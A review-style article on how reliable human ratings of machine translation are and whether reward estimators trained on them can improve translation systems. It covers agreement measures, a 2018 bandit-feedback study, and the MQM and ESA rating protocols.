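# How reliable human ratings of machine translation are, and whether a reward estimator can learn from them

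## What ratings, agreement and reward estimators are

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. The systems that do it learn mostly from millions of sentences that people have translated. Researchers call the original text the source, the system's output the translation, and a person's version of the same text, kept for comparison, the reference. A human rating gives much less information than a human translation. A rater, who may be a user, a crowd worker, a student or a professional translator, judges how good a translation is, for example by giving it one to five stars (an absolute rating) or by picking the better of two versions (a pairwise preference). Raters disagree with one another, and with themselves when they rate the same translation again. This was already a concern when people used ratings to find out which system is best,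 and it matters more now that researchers have tried to train systems on them.

Learning from ratings is worth trying because they cost less to collect than translations. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) points out that a bilingual person can read a source and its translation and rate the result far faster than they could write their own translation. A company can also collect ratings from its users for free, as Facebook did when it let people give its machine translations one to five stars. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) timed two tasks that ask for more detail than a star rating. The ten raters, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, took about five times as long to correct a sentence as to mark the wrong words in it.

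Ratings save the rater time but give the system less information. If a user gives two stars to a twenty-word translation, the rating indicates that something was wrong, but not which word was wrong, what a better translation would have been, or how the user would have rated any of the alternatives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ alternatives of that length. Feedback on only the output that the user saw is called bandit feedback. The organisers of a competition at WMT (2017), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, explain that the name comes from gambling. A gambler who pulls the arm of one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", finds out what that machine pays but nothing about the other machines.

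Reinforcement learning methods can work with so little information. The system first undergoes ordinary training on reference translations until it translates decently. It then samples translations at random according to its own probabilities, so the same source yields different wordings on different tries. Each sample gets a reward, a number that represents its quality. The training step makes samples with high rewards more likely and, in many versions, makes samples with rewards below the running average less likely. After many thousands of these steps, the system produces more of whatever earned high rewards. It needs no references during this phase.

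But it needs a new reward for every sample, and no group of raters can keep up. Letting live users steer the system directly is also unwise. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) warn that some user feedback is adversarial or unrepresentative, and say that production systems therefore log ratings first and learn from them later. They see promise in training a second model on the ratings. This reward estimator, also called a reward model, takes a source and a translation and predicts the rating people would have given. It can then score any number of new translations with almost no extra effort. They call training the estimator the simpler problem to solve first, and add that nobody had yet measured how much bias an estimator adds or how much noise it removes.

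People rate hundreds or thousands of translations, an estimator learns to predict those ratings, and the translation system trains on the predictions. A fault in the ratings can therefore reach the translation system. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used one set of ratings to study whether raters agree, whether a model can learn their judgement rather than their moods and habits, and how training on that model changes the translation system. Earlier work on learning from human feedback had not done this systematically.

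Answering the last question requires measuring the quality of the translator's output, usually by comparing it with reference translations. BLEU counts the word sequences that the output and the reference share, so a higher score is better. TER (translation edit rate) counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and divides by the reference's length, so a lower score is better. *Time Is Effort* (2025) lists TER among measures of the technical effort of correcting a translation.

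Both scores depend heavily on the reference's wording. *Correct Me If You Can* gives an example from a TED talk. The source sentence is "It was a thick forest." The reference is "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" (on the island there was dense forest), because its translator had more of the talk as context. A system that produced the correct translation "Es war ein dichter Wald" would be four edits away from the six-word reference, a TER of 67%. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) call it a severe limitation of BLEU and similar scores that a correct translation loses points for departing from the reference's wording.

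BLEU always gives a translation the same score against the same reference, whereas a human rater may score the same translation differently a second time.

### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if repeating it would give the same result, and valid if it measures translation quality. BLEU is fully reliable, but its validity is in doubt. Human ratings are generally seen as more valid but less reliable.

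*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies reliability and validity, two ideas from educational testing, to the evaluation of computer-generated text. In testing theory, the score an examiner gives differs from the score the candidate deserves by some error. Random errors vary from one occasion to the next and cancel out over many repetitions. They reduce reliability. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time and reduce validity.

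Random noise is largest for mediocre translations. Nguyen's group examined 7,200 sentences, each scored by several crowd workers. A translation with an average score of 50 could easily get individual scores anywhere from 20 to 80. Scores lay much closer together at both ends of the scale, so people agree about gibberish and about excellent sentences. One person's rating of a middling translation is therefore nearly useless, but some ratings are too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels much of the error. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 points, the error of an average of nine ratings has a standard deviation of 10.

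Errors can also be systematic. In another TED talk, a woman says, "I am a nomadic artist." The machine translated this as "Ich bin ein nomadischer Künstler", using the masculine word for artist. The person correcting the translation had no information about the speaker and left it unchanged, but the reference translation uses the feminine form. Nine raters, or nine hundred, working under the same conditions would presumably all accept the masculine form too. They would agree perfectly on a wrong verdict, and more ratings would only make it look more secure.

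A reward estimator needs more ratings to average out random errors, but it learns systematic errors because nothing in the ratings distinguishes them from quality.

High agreement is thus necessary but not sufficient for validity, as Riezler and Hagmann (2021) write in *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*. They also warn that pursuing reliability can destroy validity, through oversimplified procedures or overly strict instructions. For example, raters told only to count untranslated words would agree closely, but their counts would be a poor measure of translation quality.

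The comparison of marking with correcting shows how much ratings can depend on the rating protocol, the rules that say what a rater sees and must give. The translations came from one system and were of similar quality by automatic measures. Raters left 26% of the sentences untouched when marking errors and 0.3% when correcting the text. Quality cannot have changed that much between the two tasks, so at least one protocol is biased. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler suspect both are, because people who can edit freely tend to over-edit, and people who can only mark words cannot mark a missing one. Raters agreed with each other more when correcting than when marking, but that does not show which protocol was more accurate.

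### Krippendorff's α

Nobody can observe the score a translation deserves, so studies of reliability measure agreement instead. Inter-rater agreement is how much different raters agree on the same translation. Intra-rater agreement is how much a rater agrees with their own earlier rating of the same translation.

The share of cases in which two raters give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement because raters can match by chance. If two people each label 95% of translations "acceptable" and the rest "unacceptable" at random, without reading them, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Carletta used this arithmetic in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) to argue for measures that correct for chance.

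The measure that recurs most in this literature is Krippendorff's α, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect by chance. For scores on an evenly spaced scale, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool, whichever translations they belong to; it is what one would expect after shuffling all the ratings. If raters agree perfectly, Dₒ is 0 and α is 1. If the ratings have no more to do with the translations than shuffled ones would, the two disagreements are equal and α is 0. It can also fall below 0, when raters disagree more than chance would have them do. The formula takes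 any number of raters and tolerates gaps, which suits translation work, where few raters see every item.

For example, one rater might give four translations scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The raters differ by one point on every translation, so each squared difference is 1 and Dₒ is 1. The eight pooled ratings (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5) form 28 pairs. Three pairs have equal ratings, twelve differ by one point, eight by two, four by three and one by four, so the squared differences add up to 12 + 32 + 36 + 16 = 96. Dividing by 28 gives a Dₑ of 3.43, and α is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71.

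That is well short of 1, although the two raters put the four translations in the same order. The second rater is just more generous. A correlation would be 1 here, but Almaghout and colleagues choose α because they want to know whether raters agree on absolute quality. Someone who only wants to know which translation is better might reasonably call the disagreement harmless. Real raters also seem to differ in how they use the scale. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler found higher agreement after adjusting for these differences.

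Two variations on the example show what α cannot distinguish, and what else moves it.

| First rater | Second rater | Dₒ | Dₑ | α | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3.43 | 0.71 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2.86 | 0.65 | no, two pairs swapped |
| 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.13 | yes |

In the second row, the raters again differ by one point on every translation, but neither is always the higher one, so they agree less on the ranking. α falls only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.65. It can therefore be nearly the same for a generous rater and an erratic one, although the generous rater's error is systematic and easy to subtract.

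In the third row, the raters differ exactly as in the first, by one point and always in the same direction, but the translations are now all fairly good. The scores therefore bunch together, the disagreement expected by chance shrinks, and α drops to 0.13. Riezler and Hagmann give an extreme case in which two raters match on seven items out of eight and α is 0, because fifteen of their sixteen ratings are identical. A low α can mean that the raters were careless or that the translations were too similar for anyone to tell apart, so it is risky to compare α across studies without checking how much translation quality varies in each.

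Fleiss' κ and pairwise ranking agreement are also used alongside α. Fleiss' κ measures chance-corrected agreement among several raters. It treats scores as unordered categories, so four stars against five counts as the same disagreement as one star against five. For the first row of the table it is −0.28, because no two scores match. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, show the effect of ignoring order on real judgements. Five people rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale, and α fell from 0.76 to 0.48 when the calculation ignored the order of the steps. Pairwise ranking agreement is the share of pairs of translations that two raters put in the same order. It ignores the size of the scores, and is 6 out of 6 for the first row and 4 out of 6 for the second.

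By convention, researchers in content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspapers and speeches, treat α values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Carletta introduced these thresholds to computational linguistics, along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. She added that judgements about discourse and dialogue may be inherently harder than tasks such as sorting newspaper articles by subject.

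Almaghout and colleagues apply the 0.667 agreement threshold to translation, although it wasn't set for that purpose, and find that human raters fall well below it on a standard test set. A content analyst would hesitate to draw conclusions from such data. A model may still be able to learn from them because training can average over many ratings, but how much disagreement it can learn despite depends on how much of that disagreement is random.

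## One study followed from ratings to a retrained translator

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback*, presented in July 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward estimator on ratings of only 800 translations. They then used it to retrain a translation system, which raised the system's BLEU score by about one point. Most earlier research on learning from ratings had simulated them. A program compared each output with a reference, and the system received the result as if a user had given it.

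Kreutzer had tried and failed to improve a translation system with star ratings from eBay's users, and she suspected that the ratings were too unreliable to learn from. For this study, she, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings under conditions they could control, to see whether better agreement among raters leads to a better estimator and a better translator. They also had to decide whether to ask raters to score single translations or to compare two. Many researchers assume that people find comparing easier, but according to Kreutzer (2020), nobody had yet compared the two protocols thoroughly. Her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, retells and extends the study.

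### Collecting the ratings

Two systems translated German sentences from TED talks into English. One was trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs, and the other was the same system after further training on 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. Kreutzer writes that the team threw out identical translations and kept sentences whose references were 20 to 40 words long. They then took the 400 pairs of translations that differed least in length and most in chrF, a score that estimates quality by counting the character sequences a translation shares with its reference.

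Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations one at a time, from one star ("very bad") to five ("very good"). Fourteen other raters saw the 400 pairs and picked the better translation or said they had no preference. All were university students with fluent or native German and English, and they used an online form in five parts. They saw no reference translations, because the users of a real system would not have any. The two-sentence instructions did not explain how to weigh a wrong word against a missing one. To measure how consistent each rater was, the team repeated 100 of the pairs in a different part of the form, so each star rater had 1,000 items to score.

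Each rater most likely rated every item in their task, which affects how much data the estimator had. Heidelberg University's *HumanMT*, the public release of the ratings, describes 1,000 translations that 16 people rated with stars and 14 by preference, in files with one column per rater. On their poster, Kreutzer and colleagues report about 15 ratings for each of the 800 translations, roughly the average of 16 and 14. Their statistics fit too. They tested differences in agreement between pairs of raters, and the degrees of freedom they report (2 and 328) imply 331 agreement values. Sixteen raters form 120 pairs and fourteen form 91. The test included the star raters' scores before and after an adjustment, so their pairs count twice, which brings the total to 331. Every rater therefore shared items with every other rater on the same task.

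If so, "800 ratings" is misleading, because the raters gave about 16,000 star ratings and each score the estimator learned from was an average over about 16 people. Such an average is much steadier than one person's rating, so a company that gets one rating per translation from casual users could not expect the same result from 800 ratings.

### How far the raters agreed

Agreement was low under both protocols, with an α of 0.23 for star ratings and 0.24 for preferences. Kreutzer notes that other studies of translation ratings have found similar values. However, the team had picked pairs that differed in quality, which tends to raise α.

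| Ratings | Agreement between raters (α) | Average agreement with oneself (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, as given | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Stars, standardised per rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Stars, 8 most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Stars, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Preferences, as given | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Preferences, 5 most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Preferences, without the most disputed pairs | 0.35 | 0.57 |
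| Preferences inferred from the stars | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The 0.23 and the 0.24 come from different versions of the formula. For stars, the calculation treats the steps of the scale as equally large, while for preferences it uses only their order. To make the two comparable, Kreutzer converted the star ratings into preferences, counting four stars for one translation and three for its partner as a preference for the first. Raters agreed with each other slightly more on these inferred preferences (0.26) than on preferences stated directly. But raters' agreement with themselves fell to 0.28, presumably because an inferred preference depends on two star ratings and a small change in either can flip it.

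Standardising corrects for generous and strict raters. The team subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores, which raised α for the stars from 0.23 to 0.28. (Kreutzer calls the results Z-scores, but her formula doesn't show the division by each rater's standard deviation that Z-scores require.) Of the differences in inter-rater agreement among stars, standardised stars and preferences, only this one was statistically significant. The test probably overstates the certainty, because each rater figures in many of the 331 values. Preferences can't be corrected this way, because a rater who only picks one of two translations has no average to subtract.

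Raters who gave preferences agreed with themselves more than the others did (0.51 against 0.40), but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). One of them reached only 0.10. Kreutzer concludes that it would take more raters or more translations to tell which protocol makes people more consistent.

The largest improvement came from dropping raters. Among raters who gave stars, keeping only the eight whose self-agreement was at least 0.49 raised α between raters to 0.51. For preferences, the team set the cut-off at 0.66, which left five raters and an α of 0.39. The two results are hard to compare because the cut-offs and the numbers of remaining raters differ. The rise in α is still informative. The team chose raters for agreeing with themselves, not with each other, so people who contradict themselves evidently contradict other people too. Dropping disputed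 translations, by contrast, necessarily raises α because it removes the disagreements that α counts.

Some translations caused far more disagreement than others. The star raters were nearly unanimous about one in which a reported defibrillator had become "the abalone aed". The spread of their scores was almost three times as large for "Find out how you would survive." That is perfect English, but the system left out the second sentence of the German. A rater who reads for fluency will therefore score it higher than one who checks for completeness.

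Some omissions are easier to notice when raters compare two translations directly. For another talk, one system produced just "I have a plan for it", while the other also translated the speaker's wish that people would spend more time playing games. Kreutzer suggests that a rater may accept the short version when it appears alone, but not beside the full one. Choosing can be harder when the translations are similar. All fourteen raters preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but they split over whether Heinrich "has to wait" or "must wait" in two otherwise similar sentences, both with mistakes. A rater with no preference also cannot indicate whether both translations are good or both are bad.

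Raters found comparing translations slightly easier than awarding stars. The average ease scores were 5.7 for comparing and 4.8 for stars, on a scale where 10 means very easy. Star raters complained about having to weigh different kinds of error and about long sentences with very few but essential mistakes.

### Learning to predict the ratings

The estimator takes a German source and an English translation, split into word pieces, and predicts a score without anyone having to specify in advance what an error looks like. One recurrent network reads the source in both directions and another reads the translation, and the model joins their outputs position by position. It then slides 700 filters over the result, each covering 2 to 15 positions. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the sentence, and a final layer turns these 700 numbers into the predicted score.

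The team trained the star version to predict each translation's average standardised rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained the preference version to give the higher score to the translation that more raters had chosen.

A network of this size could memorise 800 examples. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler describe their solution in *Supplementary Material for "Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback"*. They took 10,000 source sentences from the general training data, had the untuned system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 by sentence BLEU (BLEU computed on a single sentence). During training, each batch had an 80% chance of coming from this auxiliary set and a 20% chance of coming from the human ratings.

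The team also trained estimators without human ratings. They replaced the raters' scores for the same 800 translations with sentence BLEU, and derived preferences from the difference between two BLEU scores. These simulated ratings were meant to show how well an estimator does when raters don't disagree.

To test the estimators, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the predicted scores for 1,314 further translations with those translations' TER. The correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Since a lower TER is better, a good estimator's scores should correlate negatively with TER.

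All the correlations were weak. The star estimator reached −0.22 and the preference estimator −0.13, while simulated scores gave −0.26 and simulated preferences −0.13. With 1,314 translations, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap between stars and preferences is probably real, but the smaller gaps may not be.

A correlation of −0.22 is hard to judge because TER depends heavily on the reference's wording. Kreutzer and colleagues do not report how well the raters' own average scores correlate with TER. If that correlation is also weak, an estimator that copied the raters perfectly would do badly on this test. The test also unfairly favors the simulated scores, because sentence BLEU and TER both measure closeness to a reference. Kreutzer and colleagues could instead have held back some of the rated translations and checked whether the estimator could predict their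 ratings, but that would have left even fewer than 800 to learn from.

### What the translator gained

The team set out to improve the system trained on general text, which scored 27.0 BLEU on a test set of TED talks. The system sampled five translations of each source, and the estimator scored them. The training step subtracted the running average of past rewards from each score. The team also kept the samples close to the system's best guess, because the estimator's scores were unreliable for outlandish translations unlike any it had learned from.

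| What the system learned from | Agreement between raters (α) | Estimator's correlation with TER | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | – | 27.0 |
| Star ratings directly, no estimator | 0.28 | – | 27.5 |
| Estimator from stars, all 16 raters | 0.28 | −0.22 | 28.1 |
| Estimator from stars, 8 raters | 0.51 | −0.23 | 28.1 |
| Estimator from preferences, all 14 raters | 0.24 | −0.13 | 27.8 |
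| Estimator from simulated scores | no raters | −0.26 | 28.2 |
| Estimator from simulated preferences | no raters | −0.13 | 27.8 |
| Exact score for every sample | no raters | – | 32.5 |
| TED reference translations | no raters | – | 34.3 |

The star estimator added 1.1 points and the preference estimator added 0.8. Both gains were statistically significant, and two other automatic scores, METEOR and BEER, also rose. Ordinary training on TED references added 7.3 points, so the star estimator's gain was about 15% as large.

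Most of the shortfall appears even without human ratings. The system reached 32.5 when it received an exact score for every sample, computed from references, but only 28.2 when it received predictions from an estimator trained on exact scores. Training the estimator on human ratings instead lowered the result by another 0.1. These figures suggest that having only 800 training examples did far more damage than the raters' disagreements.

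The system could also learn from the 800 rated translations directly, without an estimator. This method makes every rated translation more likely, but has a smaller effect on badly rated ones. It gained 0.5 points with both human and simulated ratings. Kreutzer attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the system adapts too closely to 800 sentences and never tries anything else. Half of the 800 translations came from the system that had already trained on TED references, so imitating them could well improve BLEU whatever their ratings were. This may be a simpler explanation for why the source of the ratings made no difference. Shuffling the ratings among the translations and retraining would test this. Kreutzer did so with the eBay ratings and found that shuffled ratings worked exactly as well as real ones, but she reports no such test here.

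### Whether agreement made the difference

Standardised star ratings had the best agreement and produced the best estimator, which in turn produced the best translator. Kreutzer concludes that the reliability of the ratings affects the quality of the estimator, and through it the quality of the translations.

Star ratings beat preferences at every step, but the simulated ratings suggest that rater agreement was not the reason. Simulated preferences involve no disagreement, yet the estimator trained on them was as poor as the one trained on human preferences, at −0.13, and led to the same 27.8 BLEU. If unreliable raters had held the preference estimator back, training on simulated preferences should have improved it.

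One objection is that the simulated preferences were weak. The team converted each pair of BLEU scores into a probability that the first translation is better, using a formula whose output changes little with differences on a scale from 0 to 1. If one translation scores 0.4 and the other 0.2, a large gap, the probability is 55%. Even a perfect score against a zero gives only 73%. Human preferences were often much stronger, as with the multi-tent communities. Kreutzer thinks this may be why simulation lost its advantage here. The two kinds of preference might therefore have given the same result by coincidence, because the human ones were noisy and the simulated ones weak.

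The format seems a more likely explanation. The star estimator had 800 scores to learn from, while the preference estimator had 400 comparisons, each covering two translations. The auxiliary data made things worse. The team also converted the 90,000 auxiliary scores into comparisons for the preference estimator, so about four fifths of its training data consisted of BLEU-based preferences, whether or not the remaining fifth came from people. It is therefore not surprising that the two versions were almost identical.

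Filtering tests this more directly because it changes the agreement between raters but not the rating format. Dropping half the star raters raised α from 0.28 to 0.51. The estimator's correlation with TER went from −0.22 to −0.23, which is within the margin of error, and BLEU stayed at 28.1, although the results varied more from run to run. Filtering the preferences also raised agreement, but the correlation became slightly weaker.

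The result means that α between individual raters, which the study set out to raise, was a poor guide to how the estimator and the translator would perform. It does not prove that reliability is irrelevant, because the estimator learns from averages. The eight remaining raters were more consistent, but each average was now based on half as many ratings. The averages may have been about as reliable as before, in which case nothing should have changed. Kreutzer is more careful at the end of the chapter than at the beginning. She leaves the general relation between reliability and later gains open, and mentions an earlier study by Aziz and colleagues in which quality scores were useful despite low agreement.

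### Whether the ratings made the difference

A more basic doubt is that the auxiliary data might have raised the system's score by a point without any human ratings. The estimator had seen 90,000 translations with their BLEU scores, so it could presumably predict BLEU a little, and the team judged the final system by BLEU.

An estimator trained on the auxiliary data alone would have shown whether the ratings added anything, but neither the supplement nor the thesis reports one. The closest evidence is that the team tried different proportions of auxiliary data and found 80% best. If they also tried 100%, the ratings did add something, but Kreutzer and colleagues do not list the proportions. Comparing human with simulated ratings doesn't answer the question, because both estimators had the same auxiliary data. Since that data made up about four fifths of their training, the small loss from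 human noise, 0.1 BLEU, is also less impressive.

In the thesis, Kreutzer says the auxiliary data not only prevent memorisation but also keep the estimator "still aligned with BLEU evaluation in the end". In the eBay experiments, an estimator trained only on users' ratings had behaved very differently from BLEU. The precaution is sensible if the goal is to raise BLEU, but it makes it harder to tell whether people's ratings can improve a translator, because BLEU then influences the estimator as well as measuring the result.

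An even more sceptical reading of such gains is that the reward hardly matters. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a system mostly samples words to which it already assigns a high probability. If every sample earns a positive reward, those words become even more probable. In a simulation with the same reward for every word, they saw this effect after a single training step. They also trained a real German–English system with BLEU as the reward. Its score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73, while its probabilities became markedly more concentrated. They suspect that this concentration, rather than the reward, accounts for many published improvements.

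It probably does not account for this one. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted the average reward from each reward, so a constant reward would have become zero and left their system unchanged. A reward that varied at random would have changed the system, but in no consistent direction.

A later experiment supports this. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a German–English system trained on general WMT data to TED talks, much as in 2018 but with a newer type of network. The system started at 20.35 BLEU. It gained at most 0.09 points with a constant reward, and about 0.1 when trained on its own translations without rewards. Both methods made its choices more concentrated. When the reward was the BLEU score of each sample, the system gained up to 4.5 points with one sample per source sentence and 6.7 points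 with five. Kiegeland and Kreutzer argue that Choshen's group may have seen small effects because a system has little to gain from feedback on the kind of text it has already trained on. When they tested that case themselves, no method added much more than half a point.

A gain of 1.1 points in 2018 is therefore hard to explain without an informative reward, although the rewards in the 2021 experiment came from references, not people. The result rules out new sentences and sharpening as the source of the gain. It doesn't show whether the 800 rated translations contributed, because an estimator that had learned only from the 90,000 translations scored by BLEU would also give an informative reward.

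### Whether people would have noticed

The retrained system was never evaluated by people. Kreutzer discusses this as a limitation in her thesis. Ideally, she writes, people would evaluate each system trained on human ratings through the same interface that collected the ratings. But comparing and tuning several systems this way would take too much effort, and because raters vary so much, each comparison would need many ratings. She therefore used human ratings to improve automatic scores.

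Her own analysis of the ratings gives some reason to doubt that one BLEU point would have been visible. She put both kinds of rating on a common scale, where 1 means that a rater preferred the TED-trained system's translation and −1 means that the rater preferred the general system's. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between sentences and between raters, she estimated the average at 0.03. This is a very slight preference for the TED-trained system, even though it scores 7.3 BLEU higher than the general system on the TED test set.

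The choice of sentences may explain part of this. The team picked pairs with a large difference in chrF, and if they ignored which system scored higher, the sample contains many cases where the general system did better than usual. In one, a speaker says Bach would have been delighted by modern pianos. "Bach" is also the German word for a stream, and the TED-trained system wrote "the stream would have been thrilled". Raters strongly preferred the general system's version, which kept the name. On an ordinary sample, the TED-trained system might have won clearly. But the raters who supplied the reward were close to indifferent between two systems seven points apart, so a gain of 1.1 points on the same measure is weak evidence that they would have preferred the retrained system.

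## Choosing what raters do and who rates

In the 2018 experiment, agreement was about equally low among students who gave stars and among students who picked the better of two translations. Organisers can also have raters mark the errors they find, show raters several translations at once, or hire professional translators instead of students or crowd workers. Almost all the research on these options was done by people who want to rank translation systems, and they only need a system's average over hundreds of translations to be reliable. A reward estimator learns from the scores of single translations, so ratings that rank systems well may still be poor training data.

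### One score, a comparison or marked errors

WMT has used most of the available protocols. In 2006, the competing research groups scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning survives. From 2008, they ranked several translations of the same source instead. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues write in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) that ranking took less effort than scoring and led to better agreement. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the top translation is good, and a system can look weak only because it was compared with strong competitors. In 2017, WMT's organisers adopted a single score from 0 to 100, partly because earlier research had found raters more consistent on a continuous scale than on one with five steps. Crowd workers, who were affordable, did much of this scoring.

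In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from WMT's 2020 competition. The professionals ranked the systems very differently from WMT's own raters. Since 2021, WMT has used expert error marking as the standard for judging automatic scores.

The protocol is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The rater highlights each error, assigns it a category such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and judges its severity. Major errors are real mistakes in meaning or grammar, while minor errors are smaller imperfections. Freitag and colleagues turn the marks into a score with fixed weights:

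MQM score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A perfect translation scores 0. Raters mark at most five errors in each segment (a sentence or a paragraph). A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25, the same as five major errors.

Suppose a German hospital note reads "Die Patientin darf am Montag nach Hause." (the patient may go home on Monday), and a system translates it as "The patient must go at home on Monday", without the full stop. One rater marks "must" as a major mistranslation, "at home" as a minor grammar error and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error. The score is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A second rater marks the same three places but considers "must" minor, because the patient goes home either way, so the score is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. The first score is almost three times the second, although the raters disagree only about the severity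 of one error.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. The weight is not based on how readers experience errors.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) keeps the marking but drops the categories. The rater would mark "must" as major and "at home" as minor, look over the marks, and give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100, perhaps 50. Kocmi and colleagues use this score instead of a formula because a sum of penalties grows with the length of the text. A note containing the faulty sentence twice would have an MQM score of 12.2, although the translation would be no worse.

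They tested both protocols on 207 segments, each with 13 English–German translations. Raters' median time per segment averaged 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM. MQM raters also need special training and can cost twice as much per hour. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM rating may cost up to ten times as much as a plain score.

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
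| The same, using only the order of the scores (Kendall's τ) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of raters with themselves after two months | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same, using only the order of the scores (Kendall's τ) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Deliberately garbled passages that raters marked | 56% | 76% |

The evidence doesn't fully support Kocmi and colleagues' conclusion that ESA raters agree more than MQM raters, both with each other and with themselves. To measure agreement between raters, they compared two ESA groups that used the same interface, but they compared their MQM group with an earlier WMT group that had used a different tool and seen the translations in a different order. The WMT group had also marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM group marked 0.53. Comparing each rater's first and second attempts is fairer, but whether ESA or MQM raters are then more consistent depends on the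 measure. ESA raters' ratings also correlated better with another group's than with their own repeat ratings, which suggests that the figures are uncertain.

Raters who mark errors can still be inconsistent about where the errors are. When MQM raters repeated the task after two months, only 29% of their marks overlapped at all with an earlier one, and 8% also had the same severity and detailed category.

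Each protocol nevertheless put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's MQM ratings. Each system's score was an average over about 156 segments, so much of the disagreement cancelled out. On single segments, Kendall's τ with WMT's MQM scores was only about 0.25 for ESA and 0.19 for the new MQM group. An estimator has to learn from ratings of single segments, where changing the protocol made little difference.

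### How much raters agree today

The broadest recent figures come from Almaghout and colleagues. In October 2026, they compared pairs of ratings by different people in three collections. Two are public WMT collections, one with MQM ratings from 2023 for two language pairs and the other with ESA ratings from 2025 for 14 language pairs in up to five domains, such as news and literature. The third is Apple's own set of MQM ratings by professionals for 70 language pairs.

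For nearly all language pairs and domains, α was below 0.667, the usual threshold for tentative conclusions. In the Apple set, only a few pairs reached it, including Russian–English and Chinese–English. Agreement was lowest for languages with few resources. It was very low for English–Maasai and near zero or negative for English–Hindi and English–Thai. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the two rounds of rating went wrong for the Hindi and Thai pairs. They also concede that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for a task this subjective.

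One language pair was far above the threshold, with an α over 0.90 in every domain. The systems were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the output was in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters were instructed to give such translations zero. Raters therefore only had to recognise the wrong variety of the language. Their scores were either zero or fairly high, and this wide spread raises α. The high α is therefore weak evidence of how well people can judge an ordinary translation.

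Almaghout and colleagues also measured whether two raters mark the same errors. Two marks match if they overlap by at least one character. The measure, F1, is 1 if all the marks match and 0 if none do. If each rater marks four errors and two of these match, F1 is 0.5.

| Agreement between raters (F1) | WMT 2023, MQM | Apple's 70 pairs, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
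| Overlapping major error | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping minor error | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Segment without errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

In both WMT collections, raters agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, although the Apple set shows the reverse. Low agreement on minor errors becomes a larger problem as translation improves, because good systems differ mainly in minor errors. MQM raters also rarely agreed that a segment was free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of their segments, which run to several sentences. When a passage is long, one rater will usually object to something in it even if another accepts the whole passage.

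### One translation on the screen or several

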